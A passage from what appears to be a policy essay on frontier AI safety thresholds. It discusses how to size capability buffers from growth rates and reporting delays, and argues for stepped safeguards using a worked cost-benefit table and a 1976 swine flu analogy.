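The last column may be plausible. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If a four-month doubling time shortened by a factor of 1.9, the buffer for an eight-month delay would rise from 4 to about 14. Across the uncertainty range, the buffer would be 6 to 64. These figures are only a rough guide, because Anthropic's index does not measure task length and the four-month figure may already include some of the acceleration.

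Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such trends overstate what models can do in real work. He finds that, for the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the buffer, which depends only on the rate of growth. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates imply. If attacks are more like messy office work than like benchmark tasks, a smaller buffer would be enough.

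The formula also needs a scale on which a quarter of the dangerous level is meaningful. A pass rate will not work, because it can jump from zero to 100% between models, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even task length is becoming difficult to measure at the frontier. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may have no measurements for some time after a model's release, or may skip the model. Reviewers who rely on these figures should include that wait in the delay.

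Anthropic gave up its buffer because it could not determine the right size. The formula does not remove that uncertainty, but it separates the delay, which a company can record, from the growth rate, which outsiders can estimate. A developer can also reduce the buffer it needs by shortening the delay. Cutting the delay from eight months to four would halve the buffer from 4 to 2.

### One threshold or several steps

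With a single threshold, a tiny difference in a test result can greatly change the response. Anterola and colleagues describe Anthropic's biology trials with experts, where the company treated a twofold improvement as a warning sign. The improvement was 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, and the company judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these differences could all be noise. A result of 1.97 should lead to almost the same response as a result of 2.

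Developers can do this by adding safeguards in steps. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards would do $500 million of harm. An *alert* means more tests and closer monitoring, *interim* safeguards add limits on who can use the model, and *full* safeguards prevent all the harm.

| Step | Total cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Probability at which it becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
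| Alert | $2 million | $50 million | 4% |
| Interim | $20 million | $250 million | 9% |
| Full | $100 million | $500 million | 32% |

Each probability is the extra cost of a step divided by the extra harm it prevents. Moving from the alert to interim safeguards costs another $18 million and prevents another $200 million of harm, so it becomes worthwhile at a probability of 9%. If full safeguards were the only option, the cut-off would be 100/500, or 20%, as before.

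At a 10% probability of danger, a developer with a single threshold would do nothing and face an expected loss of $50 million. Interim safeguards would reduce the total expected cost to $45 million, including the $20 million spent on them. At 25%, the developer with a single threshold would spend $100 million on full safeguards, while interim safeguards would bring the total expected cost to $82.5 million. The steps also make the response to new evidence more proportionate. A developer using interim safeguards at 10% would move to full safeguards after a positive study, return to the alert after the weak null study, and end even the alert after the strong one.

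The disadvantage is that full safeguards now begin at 32% instead of 20%. If the interim measures work less well than the developer believes, the model will be underprotected for longer. A company might also stay at the interim step because each new piece of evidence seems slightly too weak to justify moving to the next step.

Developers need something to measure at each step. Pistillo suggests *precursory capabilities*, smaller skills without which a model could not have the dangerous one. A developer that found them would act earlier, strengthening its safeguards whenever it could not make a convincing case that the remaining risk was low. He wants standards bodies to agree on a list, but acknowledges that an international standard usually takes about three years. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in that time. His suggestion that companies first agree on a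 partial list among themselves is therefore much more practical, though they could miss a route to the dangerous capability that does not require the skills they expected.

An interim step also works only if the next one can follow quickly. After a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in 1976, a government adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. According to some accounts that Hansen and Tickner cite, officials rejected the idea because people would fall ill before the vaccine reached them. The government instead vaccinated about 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, and the epidemic never came. Whether storing the vaccine would have been wiser depended on how fast it could reach people. An AI developer that relies on interim safeguards likewise needs to build and test the full ones in advance.
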